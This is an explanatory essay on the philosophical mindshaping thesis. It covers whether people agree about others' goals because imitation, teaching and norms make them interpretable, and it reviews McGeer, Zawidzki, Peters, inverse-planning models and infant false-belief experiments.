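# Mindshaping: Do People Agree about Goals Because They Make Themselves Interpretable?

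## What is mindshaping, and what is it meant to explain?

Mindshaping is changing a mind, one's own or someone else's, so that it comes to match a model or a norm. Imitation, teaching, correction and labelling can all do this. Since 2001 a number of philosophers have used the idea to explain why people mostly agree about what others are trying to do. Suppose a customer in a restaurant raises a hand. Peters, in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, points out that a raised hand may go with an intention to greet somebody, hail a taxi or call a waiter, among many others. The customer may also be stretching or feeling for a draught. Yet everyone who looks up assumes the customer is calling a waiter, and one comes.

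One explanation is that the onlookers are good at working out what the customer is thinking. Another is that the customer, like everyone else in the room, has learned to raise a hand that way to call a waiter, and would get odd looks for doing it for no reason. The mindshaping thesis relies mostly on the second explanation. Tadeusz Zawidzki, the philosopher who has done most to develop it, suggested in George Washington University's *Mind Games* that perhaps we are not especially insightful mindreaders, and that our real talent is for "shaping ourselves in ways that makes us easier to predict".

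### Reading minds, and why behaviour is not enough

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by ascribing beliefs, desires, intentions and goals to them. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, gives the example of a Dr Jones who darts into her office because she does not want to talk to a scheming colleague. Such a judgement about a particular person is called an attribution, and that person is its target. Some writers use "folk psychology" for any talk of minds, but Peters reserves it for the ascription of propositional attitudes, which are states whose content a sentence can express, such as the belief that it is raining.

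Mindreading is working out the mental states that a target already has, in order to explain or predict what the target does. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), it requires attributing attitudes such as belief and desire, attributing their contents, and understanding how such attitudes bear on one another. What McGeer calls the standard view holds that folk psychology exists chiefly to explain and predict behavior. Its two main versions are theory-theory and simulation theory. According to theory-theory, people understand one another by applying an informal theory of how beliefs and desires cause action, much as a scientist infers hidden causes from observations. According to simulation theory, interpreters imagine being in the target's situation and let their own minds, disconnected from action, produce the state that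 the target is probably in. As McGeer notes, the two theories differ about the mechanism, but proponents of both assume that the aim is to explain and predict.

Both also face the problem that behaviour underdetermines its interpretation, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals, beliefs and degrees of rationality. It helps to distinguish two kinds of underdetermination.

In the more familiar kind, many goals fit the same act, because an interpreter can nearly always keep a goal by adjusting the beliefs attributed along with it. The customer could want to hail a taxi, if he believes that he is standing at the kerb. Ordinary evidence makes that belief unlikely, but the evidence about what he believes is more behaviour, which also needs interpreting. One goal also fits many acts. Someone who wants a waiter may raise a hand, call out, or sit still because he believes that waving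 is rude, so correctly attributing the goal is not enough to predict what he will do.

In the other kind, different goals can fit the same behaviour if the interpreter also assumes different degrees of irrationality. Interpreters normally infer a goal from an action by assuming that the agent has picked a sensible means to it. In *Mindshaping*, a review of Zawidzki's book of the same title, Huebner (2013) describes how even young infants track goals by assuming that every agent takes the most efficient means available, and how they extend this assumption to boxes, hands and teddy bears. Without the assumption, the inference fails. Suppose the customer raises his hand while every waiter is in the kitchen. He may want a waiter and have failed to look, or he may want to stretch and be doing so competently. An interpreter can blame any misfit between a supposed goal and the behaviour on the agent's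 incompetence. In the extreme case, a player who wants to win and always finds the best move behaves exactly like a player who wants to lose but, through a perfectly systematic error, always picks the worst possible way of losing, so watching more games will not distinguish them.

An interpreter who simulates can close both gaps by filling in his or her own beliefs, preferences and standards of good sense, but this works only if the target is similar. Huebner, setting out Zawidzki's argument, says it would be unwise to assume that others have beliefs and desires like one's own without some reason to think them sufficiently like oneself. Mindshaping is supposed to give the interpreter that reason.

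### Three sources of the idea

The word "mindshaping" comes from Mameli (2001), in *Mindreading, Mindshaping, and Evolution*. He was writing about what social psychologists call expectancies, which are expectations about other people that can bring about what is expected. Huebner reports Mameli's example of gender. Adults who expect young girls to have a certain emotional repertoire keep them from toys "designed for boys" and exclude them from boyish activities. The girls' different experiences then affect how they understand themselves, and they end up behaving in ways that seem to confirm the adults' expectations. Mameli described expectancy effects as mindshaping effects of people's mindreading dispositions, which puts mindreading at the start of the causal chain. As Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* explains, his broad notion of mindshaping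 belonged to a wider study of how animals alter the environments in which they and their offspring develop, and it included cases in which one animal's action unintentionally affects another's mind.

Peters reports the definition of mindshaping from Zawidzki's 2013 book. Mindshaping happens when a cognitive mechanism that selection has favoured for the function of shaping minds makes a target mind match a model. The definition includes baby rats, which learn what to eat from odours on their mother's mouth and need no idea of what she thinks. The requirement about function excludes cases such as two people who both dread dogs because dogs have bitten them. Their minds have grown more alike, but no mechanism was working to make either match the other.

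On Zawidzki's account, human mindshaping differs from the rat's in several ways. The model can be merely possible, such as a role or an ideal that nobody yet lives up to. People find conforming to many norms rewarding in itself, and they use stories to tell one another and themselves what sort of person to be. Most importantly, Zawidzki reverses the order that Mameli's example suggests, putting mindshaping before mindreading. According to Cognition and Culture, mindshaping can be the foundation of human social life, as he claims, only if it shapes minds and not merely behaviour, does not depend on mindreading, and makes mindreading feasible.

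The most recent statement is a keynote abstract, Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*. Humans far surpass other primates at cooperating on long, complex projects with unfamiliar partners, and the orthodox explanation is that they are much better at inferring one another's thoughts. Zawidzki replies that human behaviour depends on whole networks of mental states, so the same stimulus may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it. He calls this the holism problem, which is the more familiar kind of underdetermination. His answer is that imitation, teaching, norms and the stories people tell about themselves reduce the problem by making minds more alike. Interpreters can ignore most of the possibilities because they and the people they meet have learned to find familiar facts relevant and familiar outcomes preferable. This shaping continues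 from birth throughout life, and a crucial part of it is self-regulation, by which people fit their own behaviour to social roles that make them easy for their community to interpret. The main challenge he names, bootstrapping, is to explain how people could shape one another to meet each other's expectations if they could not already read minds reliably.

Cognition and Culture opens with an older image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, though the twigs inside each are arranged differently. The image is helpful but awkward for Zawidzki, since it suggests that society might make people outwardly alike while leaving them as different inside as before.

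Victoria McGeer, the third source, developed her version independently. On her regulative view, folk psychology serves mainly to form and regulate minds through shared norms, and only secondarily to detect what is in them. She uses chess to explain this.

### McGeer's chess player

Someone new to the game must learn the rules that determine what counts as a move and what counts as winning, which another player can simply tell her. She must also learn to apply the rules and think strategically, which takes practice and a good deal of correction. Unlike knowledge of the rules, this skill comes in degrees, and it lies partly in what she notices on the board and what she expects next.

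It also brings what McGeer calls a practice-dependent epistemic gain: the learner can understand, and even predict, what other players are doing, where an untrained spectator sees pieces changing squares. She can usually see a threat in a move without having to infer it. Her opponent sees her threats in the same way, since both regulate their play by the same rules and strategies. This works only as long as both keep to them. If her opponent moves a bishop like a knight, she thinks that one of them has made a mistake, and they work out which of them it was, instead of her theorizing about what private rules he must be following.

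McGeer draws three lessons, and restates each for folk psychology.

- *The regulative lesson.* To become a chess player is primarily to acquire a capacity to shape one's own thought and action as the game requires. Understanding other players comes along with it. Likewise a competent folk psychologist is in the first place someone who thinks and acts as the norms of folk psychology require.
- *The corrigibility lesson.* A player needs some minimum of independent competence, but more importantly a disposition to learn from correction and to correct others where that is appropriate.
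- *The social infrastructure lesson.* Players go on depending on one another's comments even when they are good, because the comments keep them up to standard and push them to improve.

The core norms of folk psychology concern what to believe given one's evidence, what to desire given one's needs, and what to do given one's beliefs and desires. Other norms are local and vary a great deal. Looking someone in the eye may express respect, disrespect, honesty or aggression, depending on the culture and the two people's standing within it. The restaurant example fits the model well enough. If the waiter arrives and the customer wants nothing, the customer will probably apologise and explain that he was stretching, treating himself as answerable to the waiter's interpretation.

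McGeer considers the objection that people also understand creatures who have never had this training, such as a squirrel that runs up a tree from a barking dog. She replies that any flexible animal that survives must roughly comply with the core norms of rationality, which is enough for people to understand it roughly. Human beings can also state such norms, argue about them and regulate themselves by them, and McGeer thinks this is why people understand each other so much better than they understand squirrels.

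The chess analogy only partly fits agreement about goals, because everyone already knows that each player wants to win. A skilled observer infers a player's plan from the board, but in ordinary life the goal itself is in question. Chess players also have good reason to hide their plans while following the rules. Following shared norms therefore makes a person's behaviour intelligible *as* a move of some kind without necessarily revealing what the person is after.

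### How much the thesis claims

Hardly anyone denies that attributions sometimes shape people, or that people sometimes read minds. The disagreement is about priority, and Peters quotes Zawidzki's own description of it as a "difference in emphasis". Peters sets out four strengths that a claim about the purpose of attributing beliefs and desires might have:

1. *Only shaping.* Such attributions involve mindshaping and serve it, and mindreading plays no part.
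2. *Mainly shaping.* They serve primarily to shape minds, but sometimes involve mindreading as well.
3. *Both equally.* They involve and serve the two alike.
4. *Mainly reading.* They serve primarily to read minds, but sometimes shape them.

McGeer and Zawidzki defend the "mainly shaping" view, and both expressly allow for mindreading. Peters defends the "both equally" view. Defenders of the standard view typically accept something like "mainly reading", so evidence that attributing a mental state to someone sometimes changes that person does not count against their view.

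Peters reads McGeer and Zawidzki as also committed to what he calls the primacy thesis, that mindreading derives from mindshaping and works as well as it does only because of it. This goes beyond a claim about what attributing mental states is for, since one could think that most everyday attributions are attempts to influence people and still hold that they succeed only because speakers can read minds. The most contested part of the thesis is the claim that mindreading depends on mindshaping because there would otherwise be too many interpretations to search.

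The claim that mindshaping is prior to mindreading can also mean different things. Zawidzki's book "concerns phylogenetic priority" (quoted in a review in Metapsychology), meaning the order in which capacities evolved. McGeer writes about what people mostly do now when they make attributions. As Peters observes, a trait may have evolved for one function yet rarely perform it in daily life, so finding that people read minds more often than they shape them would count against McGeer's view more directly than against Zawidzki's.

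### Three claims about agreement

"People agree about goals because of mindshaping" can mean at least three things.

Agreement can mean that the interpreters are alike, drawing the same conclusion because they have had similar training. They would then agree even if the conclusion were wrong or the target had no mind. McGeer cites a study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), who showed viewers an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers explained the scene in terms of thoughts, feelings and goals, and their explanations were surprisingly similar. The triangles were not following norms, though the people who animated them may have been.

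It can mean that *targets keep to norms*. The customer raises his hand in the recognised manner and for the recognised reason, so the conclusion his interpreters share is also correct. McGeer's chess players illustrate both this claim and the claim about interpreters, since the same training teaches them to make readable moves and to read other players' moves. Zawidzki's abstract also combines the two claims, introducing the likeness of interpreters almost in passing with the remark that other people have been shaped "as we have". But one claim can be true without the other. A foreign visitor may read the local gestures perfectly after a month and still produce the wrong ones.

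It can also mean that *attributions alter targets*. People may then reach a shared conclusion that is false at first but becomes true because they act on it. Mameli was interested in this process, and the psychological literature on self-fulfilling expectations bears on it. Such findings only weakly support the other two claims. A teacher's expectation could change a pupil even if people did not generally keep to shared norms, and even if observers who had never met would interpret the pupil differently.

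The idea that people *make themselves* interpretable also covers several kinds of behaviour. This report distinguishes them below because the examples in McGeer, Zawidzki and Peters are otherwise easy to confuse, though none of the three draws the distinction in these terms.

Signalling is acting in a way that makes a goal one already has easier to recognise. For example, a customer who wants a waiter raises his hand a little higher than he needs to and holds it there. Conforming is acting as if one had a recognised goal while preferring something else, as when a guest who would rather go home picks up a menu because that is what guests do. (McGeer uses "conforming" more broadly, to include people who wholeheartedly want what the norm prescribes.) Internalising is coming to have a goal that others thought one had, or that one acted out.

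In one of Peters's invented examples, conforming turns into internalising. Will, a passionate cabinetmaker, wishfully believes that his sixteen-year-old son Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker too. He gives Ron a hand plane and a chisel for his birthdays, shows him how to use them and praises his efforts. At first Ron practises to keep his father's attention, which he enjoys, and not because he wants the trade, so he is conforming. Gradually he comes to want to be a cabinetmaker, and then he has internalised the goal. If he had wanted this from the start and left his work where his father would see it, he would have been signalling.

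Mindshaping must change a mind and not merely behaviour, and only internalising clearly does this. Signalling makes an existing goal more visible without changing it, and conforming may leave the underlying preference unchanged for years. Yet Ron would look much the same planing a board in all three cases. The belief that he wants to be a cabinetmaker is true if he is signalling and false if he is conforming. If he has internalised the goal, the belief is true partly because his father held it before it was true.

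## Does reading minds depend on shaping them?

A stranger watching Ron plane a board could not tell whether he wants the trade or only his father's attention. People resolve this kind of uncertainty about one another many times a day and rarely notice it. Zawidzki's main argument for the primacy thesis is that they could not do this by inference alone, and that they manage because shaping has already made the people around them easy to interpret. The argument concerns tractability, meaning whether an ordinary person has the time and computing power to solve the problem.

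### The tractability argument

The philosopher Pierre Jacob reconstructs the argument in his Cognition and Culture essay. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits indefinitely many sets of beliefs and desires.
2. An attribution is sound only if the interpreter has ruled out the rival attributions that fit the same behaviour.
3. No individual can rule them out by inference in the time that everyday dealings allow.
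4. Shaping makes the members of a group alike, and so removes most of the rivals before anyone starts to interpret.
5. Therefore mindreading depends on mindshaping.

The conclusion that reading minds depends on shaping them needs two more assumptions. The first is that everyday attributions are mostly sound, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. The second is that only shaping could rule out enough rival attributions, and most of the criticism is about this assumption.

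The argument applies to what Zawidzki calls full-blown mindreading, the attribution of beliefs and desires as philosophers understand them. Such states are hard to track partly because a person always thinks of a thing in some particular way. Someone may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although they were the same man. Another reason is holism, meaning that the belief a person forms from a piece of evidence depends on their other beliefs. In *How to Interpret Infant Socio-Cognitive Competence*, Zawidzki (2011) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut planting a flag on the moon. Most viewers come to believe that people have been there, while a conspiracy theorist comes to believe that Hollywood staged the photograph.

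Jacob compares this to the Duhem-Quine thesis about science. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, a scientist can always keep the hypothesis and give up one of the assumptions. An interpreter can always keep an attribution in the same way.

### Sally and the marble

Developmental psychologists have a standard test of whether a child understands that people can believe something false. A puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another puppet, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Children reliably give the accepted answer, the basket, only after about the age of four. Most younger children point to the box.

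The accepted answer assumes a lot. If Sally goes to the basket, Zawidzki says, she may be looking for something else, she may have learned of the move and forgotten it, or she may know that she is in an experiment on false belief and be playing along. Or somebody may have told her about the move while she was out, in which case she will go to the box. Each possibility requires only a small change in Sally's other beliefs or desires, and nothing the child has seen rules it out. Zawidzki concludes that a proper test for mastery of the concept of belief would require children to hesitate when they have little evidence, and perhaps to look for more.

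By that standard most adults would fail too, since they do not hesitate about Sally either. A defender of mindshaping can reply that adults are right not to hesitate, because they have learned how such stories go and live among people who put things away and expect to find them where they left them. This is reasonable, but a defender who says it can no longer claim that understanding belief involves checking the alternatives. The Sally story shows that alternatives always exist, but not that anyone has to rule them out.

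The existence of rival attributions also matters less than it seems, because an attribution "fits" the behaviour if the two do not contradict each other, and it may still be wildly improbable. Some cases are also harder to interpret than others. Where goals and actions are closely connected, as Huebner explains, an interpreter can get by assuming that the agent takes efficient means. The connection is much looser for beliefs about democracy, racial equality or gentrification. Somebody who sells a flat and moves across town may be protesting against gentrification, profiting from it, or following a job. But much agreement about goals concerns easier cases, such as a woman walking towards a door with her keys out. Zawidzki thinks that interpreters can follow such simple goals without attributing beliefs at all, so his argument is least needed to explain agreement about goals where that agreement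 is most common.

### Must an interpreter exclude every rival?

Jacob disputes that a sound attribution must exclude its rivals. He relies on the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between two ways a belief can be warranted. A person may have reasons for it that she could give, or she may simply be entitled to it. Someone who sees a cup on the table is entitled to believe it is there so long as her vision is reliable, even if she has never considered whether her vision is reliable. Jacob suggests that the child who says "the basket" is entitled to her answer in the same way. She need not have ruled out, or even considered, the possibility that someone tipped Sally off.

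He adds that even a scientific hypothesis only has to do better than its relevant competitors. Nobody expects a chemist to refute the sceptic who doubts that there is an external world, and everyday attributions of mental states should face a lower standard still. Jacob holds that competing attributions can be brought into the open and tested only in conversation, so a creature without language might be entitled to beliefs about others' minds that it could never defend. If so, mindreading may not be intractable in Zawidzki's sense, and Jacob thinks the question whether mindshaping could work without mindreading then becomes largely idle.

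The first part of this seems right, since nobody excludes every rival in any other area of life. But entitlement depends on reliability, and the objection does not explain why attributions are reliable. Vision is reliable partly because light and solid objects behave in stable ways. Quick guesses about people's minds can be reliable only if something about people is comparably stable, and a defender of mindshaping can say that shaping creates this stability. That argument is about reliability instead of search, so Jacob's objection does not apply to it.

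Zawidzki (2019), in *A new perspective on the relationship between metacognition and social cognition*, similarly argues that an interpreter who works by theory needs laws connecting mental states with one another and with behaviour, and that these would be extremely complex and full of exceptions. She might reach reliable results, but it is hard to see how she could do so at conversational speed. An interpreter who simulates needs no such laws and is quick, but she will often be wrong about people unlike herself. Some theorists propose a hybrid in which theory takes over when the target is unlike the interpreter. Zawidzki replies that the complexity returns in those cases.

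He does not call the problem devastating, and it probably is not. An interpreter who usually simulates, and theorises roughly on the few occasions when simulation fails, might do well enough. But she would have trouble recognising those occasions, since a simulation can run smoothly even when it is of the wrong mind.

### Stereotypes and other short cuts

Peters grants that shaping may help to cut down the possibilities but argues that other things could too. One alternative comes from the philosopher Kristin Andrews, who notes that people often interpret others through social stereotypes. A stereotype makes an interpreter attend to some information about a person and ignore the rest, which leaves fewer interpretations to consider. Peters also mentions implicit biases, which are largely automatic evaluations of social groups, and the tendency to assume that others think as we do. If habits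 like these are built into the mind, the search is narrow from the start. Peters does not insist that this proposal is correct, because he needs only a plausible way to narrow the search without shaping.

A reviewer of Peters's paper suggested that stereotypes might be reliable only because of shaping. Peters answers that stereotypes often track facts that were there already. He cites the psychologist Lee Jussim, who concluded from a survey of the research that many accurate stereotypes are accurate because people are sensitive to base rates (how common a trait is in a group). Jussim thinks self-fulfilling prophecies are unlikely to explain this accuracy.

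This answer works against the idea that stereotypes make themselves true, but less well against Zawidzki, whose notion of shaping includes imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms. Suppose someone assumes that a stranger in a suit, waiting outside an office with a folder, has come for an interview. Her assumption is accurate because it matches a base rate she had no part in producing. But that base rate exists because generations of applicants learned to dress like that, so a fact can predate the interpreter and still be a product of shaping. Other base rates plainly do not come from shaping, such as the fact that people coming in from the cold want to get warm. Peters has therefore shown that shaping is not the only possible source of useful short cuts, but it remains unsettled how many of the short cuts people actually use would still work without it.

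### Inverse planning

A more precise rival to the tractability argument comes from computational models of how people infer goals. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum describe this inference as inverse planning. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. An interpreter runs the process backwards and asks which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. By Bayes' rule, for an action *a*, a goal *g* and a belief *b*,

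P(*g*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*, *b*) × P(*g*, *b*)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely it was, before the action, that the person had that goal and that belief. The term before it is the likelihood, or how probable the action would be for someone who had them. The likelihood is where the assumption of efficient action comes in. A common choice is

P(*a* | *g*, *b*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*a*; *g*, *b*))

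where *U* measures how well the action serves the goal, given the belief, and β is the agent's degree of rationality. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action. A negative β describes somebody who systematically prefers the worst action, like the chess player who tries to lose and always fails. Modellers normally assume that β is positive, which removes that interpretation by fiat.

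Invented numbers for the customer who raises his hand in a restaurant illustrate how this works. For simplicity, his beliefs count as part of his goals.

| Goal | Prior | Chance of raising a hand like this, given the goal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a waiter | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Stretch | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Hail a taxi | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.00006 |

If other goals would hardly ever lead to a raised hand, the probability that he wants a waiter is 0.12 divided by the sum of the products, or about 96 per cent. The interpreter can act on this even though she still thinks there is a very small chance that he wants a taxi. Inverse planning thus supports Jacob's point that an attribution can be good without ruling out the alternatives.

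It also shows that the inference depends on convention. Suppose the restaurant is in a place where raising a hand to a waiter is rude, so customers who want a waiter do it only one time in a hundred. The product for calling a waiter falls to 0.002, and stretching becomes the best explanation, with a probability of about 71 per cent. The man's movement and the interpreter's powers of reasoning are the same, and only the convention has changed. Jumping over a wall is an efficient way to reach the other side in any society, but raising a hand is an efficient way to get a waiter only where waiters have learned to respond to it. So an interpreter who assumes that a conventional action is efficient is already relying on the shared practice.

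Proponents of mindshaping respond to inverse planning by asking where the priors and likelihoods come from, and why they fit the target. In a laboratory model, the researcher usually supplies a short list of possible goals. A diner has to acquire her own list, and calculation will not help her if the true goal is not on it. She can learn a great deal by observing people, with no shaping of her own mind beyond ordinary experience. But what she learns will be useful with strangers only if they resemble the people she has watched. Similar bodies and surroundings account for some of the resemblance. Zawidzki claims that, for beliefs and preferences that vary freely, shaping has to account for the rest.

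Apperly (2025), a psychologist who counts mindreading as a form of coordination, has since asked why adults who all have the concepts of belief and desire still differ in how well they use them. If mindreading relies on socially constructed expectations, and people's exposure to these varies, then people should find it easier to read those who are more similar to them. The best mindreaders overall should be those who can adjust to different degrees of similarity. In a symposium abstract from June 2026, Apperly reports evidence for both predictions from 2,500 adolescents and adults, using a new task built from crowdsourced material. The result fits the mindshaping view well, but simulation theorists would also expect it, since someone who projects her own mind onto others will do best with people like herself. On either account, similarity would help whether or not upbringing had produced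 it.

### How could shaping start?

If mindreading depends on shaping, then shaping has to work without mindreading. This seems difficult, and the difficulty is called the bootstrapping problem. A teacher apparently needs to know what her pupil has misunderstood, someone copying a craftsman needs to see what he is trying to make, and a person correcting a mistake has to tell it apart from an unusual intention.

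His solution is that the early forms of shaping need much less than full mindreading. They rely on imitation detailed enough that a learner copies even the steps whose purpose she does not see, and on teaching, together with children's readiness to learn from it. They also rely on what the psychologist György Gergely calls the teleological stance, the capacity to divide behaviour into goals and rational means of achieving them. Suppose a child watches her mother open a nut with a stone. The child recognises the goal because the movements make sense as a way of opening the nut. She copies them, including a pointless tap at the start. When she puts the stone in the wrong place, her mother can move her hand without either of them having to think about what the other believes.

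Infants seem to have something like the teleological stance. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes experiments in which nine-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over an obstacle to approach a large one. The infants took the movement to have a goal, and when the situation changed they could infer the circle's new action, such as moving in a straight line when nothing was in the way. The paper proposes that children later build explanations in terms of mental states on this earlier, non-mentalistic way of interpreting action. According to Zawidzki, the stance appears as early as six and a half months.

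The harder evidence comes from versions of the Sally test that do not require speech. Infants look longer at events they did not expect. Onishi and Baillargeon found in 2005 that when an agent had not seen a toy move, 15-month-olds looked longer if she went straight to where it really was than if she went to where she had left it. When she had seen it move, the pattern reversed. Many psychologists conclude that infants attribute false beliefs long before they can talk about them. Results on such tasks vary a good deal, but the effect seems to be real.

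In a more elaborate experiment by Scott and Baillargeon, 18-month-olds first saw an adult hide a key in a toy penguin that came apart in the middle, and then put the penguin together. Assembled, it looked just like a second penguin made in one piece. Later, while the adult was away, a gloved hand assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent cover, then put the one-piece penguin under an opaque cover. When the adult came back with her key, the infants expected her to reach for the opaque cover. Scott and Baillargeon say the infants must have reasoned that the adult would mistake the visible penguin for the one-piece toy, and so wrongly conclude that the two-piece penguin was under the opaque cover. If she had watched the hand place the penguins, the infants expected her to reach for the transparent cover.

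Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, interpret the wider evidence in the same way. They hold that infants infer an agent's mental states and use them, together with a principle of rationality, to predict what the agent will do. This resembles inverse planning, and it suggests that children reason about other people's minds before anyone has had much time to shape theirs. Zawidzki thinks a more modest interpretation is enough. On his view, infants track the agent's goal, the means available, and the information she has had access to, which they pick up from cues such as the direction of her gaze. They can do this without attributing to her unobservable states that combine to cause her behaviour.

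One way to decide between the two interpretations is to look for characteristic mistakes. In The Brains Blog's *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”* (2013), Zawidzki credits Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly with the first precise account of an ability between generalising about behaviour and having a full theory of mind. Their account predicts which mistakes someone with only this ability should make. One of Apperly's examples, which Zawidzki cites in the 2011 paper, fits this idea. Five- and six-year-olds played with an eraser that looked like a die, then said that a puppet who had only seen it would treat it as an eraser, although the puppet had no reason to think it was one. Children of this age normally pass the Sally test, so a child can predict behaviour based on a false belief without grasping that people see the same object under different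 descriptions, which full-blown mindreading requires. This does not refute the richer interpretation of the infants, but it is hard to reconcile with Scott and Baillargeon's claim about the penguins.

But this kind of answer to the bootstrapping problem may weaken the claim that shaping comes before mindreading. Schuwerk and Rakoczy count the basic teleological stance, which they date to the end of the first year, among the first forms of theory of mind. If it is one, shaping depends on a simple kind of mindreading and comes before only the sophisticated kind. Zawidzki can accept this, because the claim in his 2013 book was about the sophisticated kind. Huebner agrees with him but wonders how radical the conclusion then is. Even the weaker claim needs more evidence. In June 2026, Ildikó Király, who works on early childhood, asked whether imitation, teaching and the understanding of fictional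 characters can achieve subtle cooperation without simple forms of theory of mind.

It is also unclear how much the evidence from infants matters here. Zawidzki's claim is about evolution, and Metapsychology quotes his remark that human development is "not directly relevant" to it. His claim could therefore be true even if infants do attribute beliefs, since evolution might have built in an ability that first became useful because of shaping. By the same reasoning, evidence that infants lack the ability gives his claim little direct support.

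Great apes are more relevant to his claim. According to research Zawidzki cites, chimpanzees can recognise that another's perception is misleading but show no capacity to attribute false beliefs. Yet Huebner reports that non-human primates establish hierarchies and use threats to enforce local rules about feeding, grooming and mating. If this counts as shaping, then shaping without full-blown mindreading exists. Fitzpatrick (2024), in *Mindshaping in nonhuman great apes*, treats apes as a crucial test and asks how complex their culture and cooperation can become without reasoning about beliefs. He considers social learning, teaching and social norms separately. It matters which of these practices apes have, because enforcing a rule with threats may change only behaviour, whereas Zawidzki needs shaping that changes minds. If apes turned out to have all three in a developed form, Zawidzki would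 have to explain why they still do not cooperate as humans do.

Huebner suggests that the two abilities developed in stages, with neither coming first as a whole. Simple shaping of behaviour made groups regular enough for a basic ability to read minds to be useful. That ability allowed people to communicate by language, which gave them richer representations of goals and values. A culture could use ideals to shape its members only after that, and people came to attribute beliefs and desires in the full sense only later still. Huebner admits that this would be hard to establish. Still, it answers the bootstrapping problem more easily than a strict order does, because each ability needs only a slightly simpler version of the other.

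In *The origins of mindreading*, Fenici and Zawidzki (2020) offer a model of the step to full-blown attribution, which is the hardest to explain. They argue that many attributions of mental states characterise a person's practical commitments rather than simply describing inner causes of behaviour, and that they may have evolved as a linguistic device for making such commitments explicit. On this account, an early speaker who said that a companion meant to guard the camp would mainly have been stating publicly that he was answerable for guarding it. People could use such a remark to coordinate before anyone had a theory of what went on in his mind.

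### Is an attribution a judgement?

Peters doubts that any attribution could be so independent of evidence about minds. As he states it, the primacy thesis includes the claim that attributing beliefs and desires mainly involves a practical capacity for shaping people, not a capacity to track attitudes they already have.

Against this claim, Peters first distinguishes judging that Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker from merely saying so. People can say it for any purpose, but the debate about folk psychology concerns judgements, and to judge something is to commit oneself to its truth. Nobody can do that at will. Someone looking at a clear sky cannot come to believe that it is raining just because they are offered money. A judgement therefore typically requires some evidence, and evidence that Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker is evidence about an attitude he has. If so, the ability to track existing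 attitudes is part of making attributions from the start.

Peters considers three replies on behalf of McGeer and Zawidzki. The first is that an attribution is a judgement about commitments. When a colleague says that the meeting is on Tuesday, someone who attributes that belief to her holds only that she is now answerable for the claim, which requires only attention to what she said and to the norms of assertion. Peters answers that people also watch for signs of doubt, and that noticing doubt means tracking a state of mind. If the colleague sounded obviously uncertain, they would hesitate to attribute the belief or the commitment to her, because they would not expect her to live up to it.

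This is persuasive about belief but less so about commitment. People often hold others to things they said half-heartedly, as when a friend who mumbled that he would help with a move gets a call on the day. Fenici and Zawidzki could treat such cases as the original ones. But that would explain how people bind one another, and they would still need to explain how anyone came to believe that the friend wanted to help.

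Another possible reply is that attributers believe what suits them, so Will thinks that Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker because Will would like him to. Peters answers with the psychologist Ziva Kunda's work on motivated reasoning. Kunda found that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence to make it look reasonable, and so preserve what she called an "illusion of objectivity". Will would therefore need some sign that Ron, his son, is interested in cabinetmaking. But wishful attributions can use evidence and still be inaccurate, since people may search memory for support and ignore everything else. Peters allows that mindreading may often result in confabulation, so his argument establishes that attribution involves an epistemic process but leaves its accuracy open.

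The remaining reply is that an attribution may be about the future. McGeer and Zawidzki hold that when a person says what she wants, she partly commits herself to acting accordingly, and can be confident that the statement will come true because she will make it true herself. Zawidzki extends this to children who come to fit their caretakers' interpretations. Peters objects that nobody controls another person the way she controls herself, and quotes McGeer making the same point in 1996. A parent does have some influence, but her confidence that a particular child will grow into a description presumably rests on how he has responded so far, which again is evidence about the child.

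The argument shows only that attribution involves tracking, not that tracking is its main purpose. McGeer and Zawidzki have a separate reason for thinking that the main purpose is shaping. When somebody acts contrary to a belief that others have attributed to her, the others often criticise her instead of revising the attribution. If a man says that he believes in paying taxes and then boasts of evading them, people call him a hypocrite. Zawidzki thinks that this makes most sense if attributions serve to shape minds. Peters replies that it makes equal sense if they serve both to track and to shape minds, and that the criticism may even serve to keep the original attribution reliable. Since both views predict the criticism, it is not evidence for one over the other.

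### What remains of the primacy thesis

Peters's argument defeats the strong claim that attributing mental states mainly involves a non-epistemic capacity, at least for attributions that people sincerely believe. The claim may still be true of much talk about minds, such as telling a toddler that she wants to share. The claim that mindreading needs shaping is unproved, because stereotypes, shared needs and the assumption that people act efficiently can each rule out rival interpretations too. There is better support for the weaker claim that shaping makes attributions more reliable, particularly when the action is conventional or the belief is abstract, because it helps to make the interpreter's prior expectations fit the person being interpreted. It remains open whether sophisticated mindreading evolved late and because of shaping.

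Peters instead proposes that the two are complementary, so that effective mindreading depends on shaping and effective shaping depends just as much on mindreading. Part of his reason is that attributions shape people more strongly when the attributer is convinced of them and the target can tell. The mutual dependence is plausible, but the equality is harder to justify. Peters concedes that shaping can occur when the attributer lacks conviction, and says only that its effects are likely to be weaker. By that standard, mindreading helps shaping but isn't necessary for it, just as Peters objects to Zawidzki that shaping helps mindreading but isn't necessary for it. Two abilities can also depend on each other unequally, and the balance may differ between calling a waiter and working out why someone left a marriage.

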